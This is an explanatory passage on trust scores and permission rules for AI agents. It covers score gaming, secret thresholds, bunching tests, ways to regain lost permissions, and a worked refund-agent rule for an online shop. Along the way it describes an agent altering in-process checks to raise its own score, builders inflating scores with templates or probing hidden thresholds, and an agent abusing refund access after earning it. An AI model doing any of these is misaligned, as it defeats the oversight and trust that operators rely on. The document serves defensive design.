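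AWS enforces permissions outside the agent's process, but some of the checks that feed the score run inside it. If an agent could alter those checks, it might raise its own score and gain permissions that the gateway would accept. Moving every check outside the process slows each call and makes the system more expensive. Permanent logs can conflict with laws that require companies to delete personal data. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest encrypting each record with its own key, so that destroying the key makes the record unreadable.

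**A trial without enforcement.** Before a rule takes effect, an operator can calculate what it would do while leaving everyone's permissions unchanged. In the earlier example with 10,000 agents, the operator could watch the 100 wrongly flagged agents work normally and see that they did no harm, but the 10 compromised agents would also keep their write access during the trial.

Microsoft's "shadow mode" avoids that danger by returning simulated results instead of carrying out any of the agent's actions. The agent then does no useful work, and the later steps of a long task depend on those simulated results.

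Neither kind of trial can reveal gaming, because builders have no reason to inflate a score that controls nothing. The trials also miss any feedback from lost permissions. The operator can look for both effects by enforcing the rule for a random group of agents and comparing them with the rest. Microsoft's tutorial describes a staged release that sends 5 per cent of real traffic through a new version before the full launch. In its example, that stage lasts half an hour, but builders would need much longer to learn where a threshold is and how to reach it.

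### Secrecy and rules that expect gaming

Gaming gets worse when an operator discloses the rule, according to *Manipulation-Proof Prediction* (2023), a project page from CDEP, a research centre at Columbia University. But keeping the rule secret hurts honest parties, who cannot improve if they do not know what counts, and it may conflict with the right to an explanation in European law.

An owner who can adjust an agent's score and see whether it gets the permission can also discover a secret threshold. If the threshold lies between 0 and 100, the owner can locate it to within one point in seven tries by halving the range each time. A reasonable compromise is to publish what the score measures and tell each party which events lowered its score, but keep secret which tasks are planted and when audits take place.

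Another approach is to design a rule that still works after people have adapted to it. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes how to do this by accounting for how hard each behaviour is to manipulate. A behaviour that is easy to fake gets less weight, even if it predicted well before anyone had a reason to fake it.

Suppose test results and written reasons predict safety equally well at first, so each counts for half of an agent's overall score. A careful agent gets 90 for tests and 70 for reasons, and a careless one gets 60 for both, so their overall scores are 80 and 60. The careless agent's builder then adds a template that raises its mark for reasons to 100, and both agents score 80. If tests had 90 per cent of the weight, the careful agent would score 88 and the careless one 64, even with the template. The drawback is that the operator makes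 less use of written reasons, which were good evidence when nobody was gaming them.

Björkegren and colleagues tested their method in a large field experiment in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded their phone use, and received payments under rules based on those records. The researchers also offered randomly assigned rewards for changing each behaviour, to measure how hard it was to change. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reports that rules designed with this method outperformed rules from standard machine learning. The method is meant to work even when people know the rules in full.

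This evidence is unusually direct, because people had money at stake and could respond to the actual rule. But it comes from phone use, where researchers could pay for small changes and measure the response. An operator would have to measure how hard it is to manipulate each part of an agent's score, and repeat the work whenever someone finds an easier method. A rule that anticipates the wrong kind of gaming could do worse than one that doesn't account for gaming at all.

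The paper has been revised several times since. The July 2023 version is titled *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, and the October 2025 version describes its rules as "robust", where the 2020 title had "proof". The 2025 summary also states the main result specifically for linear rules, which multiply each behaviour by a weight and add the results.

### A test for bunching

If a rule is already in force, its scores may show whether parties have crowded just above the threshold. The economist Justin McCrary published a standard test in 2008, in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*. It estimates how densely cases are packed just above the threshold (f₊) and just below it (f₋), using a separate smooth curve for each side. The size of the jump is

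θ = ln(f₊) − ln(f₋)

and its standard error, which measures how much θ would vary by chance, is approximately

√[ 4.8 × (1/f₊ + 1/f₋) / (n × h) ]

where n is the number of cases and h is the width of the range of scores that the test uses around each point. A θ about twice its standard error or more is unlikely to be chance.

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents and uses a width of 5 points. Each point just above the threshold contains 3 per cent of the agents, and each point just below contains 1.5 per cent. Then θ is 0.69 and the standard error is 0.31, so the jump is probably real. With 200 agents, the standard error would be 0.69, and even a twofold jump could easily be due to chance.

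The test takes almost no work if the company has enough agents, but like any evidence of bunching, it can't distinguish false records from honest effort. It also misses gaming that raises every score by the same amount, because the whole distribution then moves without a jump. Agents above the threshold may do different work, which can change their scores, so the company should run the test on scores from before any promotion took effect.

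### Ways to regain permissions

A party that has lost permissions needs some way to recover, or false alarms will accumulate. The simplest is to let old evidence expire. In *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, the penalty for an anomaly shrinks exponentially:

penalty after t days = 100 × e^(−t/λ)

If λ is 7 days, the penalty falls to 13.5 after two weeks, before the software applies the penalty's weight in the score. A tool that misbehaved can also wait two weeks, so the scheme keeps a lifetime count of revocations. By default, a tool must spend at least 7 days under observation after its first revocation, 14 after its second, 28 after its third and 56 after its fourth and any later ones. A safe tool revoked four times because of false alarms would wait as long as a dangerous tool revoked four times.

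Good evidence can expire too, which prevents an agent from relying on tests that no longer fit its work. Expiry puts agents that work rarely at a disadvantage. If evidence lasts six months, an agent that prepares annual accounts will start each year's accounts without any.

An owner can also appeal to a person, but needs to know which events lowered the score, not just the final number. Appeals take up reviewers' time. If the owners of all 110 flagged agents in the 10,000-agent example appealed, reviewers would have to examine every case to release the 100 safe agents. If they also wrongly released one in ten of the compromised agents, one of the 10 would return to work.

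Supervised work can let a restricted agent produce evidence that it otherwise could not. At Larsen and Moghaddam's "assist" level, 300 sound proposals in a row would give the operator some evidence about how the agent would use the permission it lost. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take ten hours. Because the agent is supervised, the proposals are weaker evidence of what it would do alone.

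### Revising "above 90, full access"

Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers customers, issues refunds and deletes accounts. The shop gives the agent full access when its behaviour score is above 90, much like the top tier in AWS's design.

With separate trust for each skill, the agent may issue refunds when it scores above 90 for refunds, and polite answers about delivery times no longer count towards that score. If there is also a fixed ceiling, the agent cannot delete accounts or issue refunds above a set value, so staff must handle account deletions and larger refunds themselves.

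The shop still cannot tell from a score of 90 how likely a wrong refund is. It therefore requires a supervised record before the agent can issue refunds alone, and raises its limit in steps. This takes ten hours of a reviewer's time for each new agent. A reviewer who does not benefit from the agent's work approves every promotion, which delays the promotion of good agents.

For demotions, the shop acts at once on clear signs of danger and asks a person about the rest. It compares the agent's log with the bank's record of payments, and it tells owners what counts. The finished rule looks like this:

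| Part of the rule | Final version |
|---|---|
| Ceiling | Refunds only, up to $200 each and $2,000 a day, whatever the score |
| First promotion | 300 sound refund proposals in a row and no failed planted case |
| Steps | $50 per refund at a refund score of 80, $100 at 85, $200 above 90 |
| Clear danger | A failed planted case or a payment to an unknown account stops refunds at once |
| Decline | A fall of more than 10 points in a week, or three weekly scores below the current step, moves the agent to the step its score supports |
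| Ambiguous warning | A person approves each refund until a review, within 24 hours |
| Penalties | One for each cause, and none for refusals due only to a low score |
| Checks | Random audit of 5 per cent of refunds each day, and a test for bunching every three months if there are enough agents |
| Recovery | An appeal within two days, or 50 sound proposals under supervision |
| Expiry | Evidence older than six months no longer counts |
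| Launch | One month without enforcement, then three months of enforcement for a random half of the agents |

Most of these numbers are starting guesses, which the shop should change once it has results. For example, the recovery requirement is deliberately lenient, since 50 sound proposals rule out only failure rates above about 6 per cent.

The rule still cannot stop an agent from earning the permission honestly and then abusing it. Suppose an agent sends ten false $200 refunds a day to accounts that look normal. A 5 per cent audit has about a 40 per cent chance of catching at least one each day, provided that auditors can recognise a false refund. On average the theft would last two and a half days and cost $5,000. An owner who expects to earn more than that from honest work has little reason to try it.

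The ceiling gives less protection when many agents fail together. If the shop runs 200 copies of the same agent and one malicious message works on all of them, they could send out $400,000 in a day. A limit on total refunds across all copies would reduce that loss, but on a busy day it would delay refunds that the shop owes its customers.
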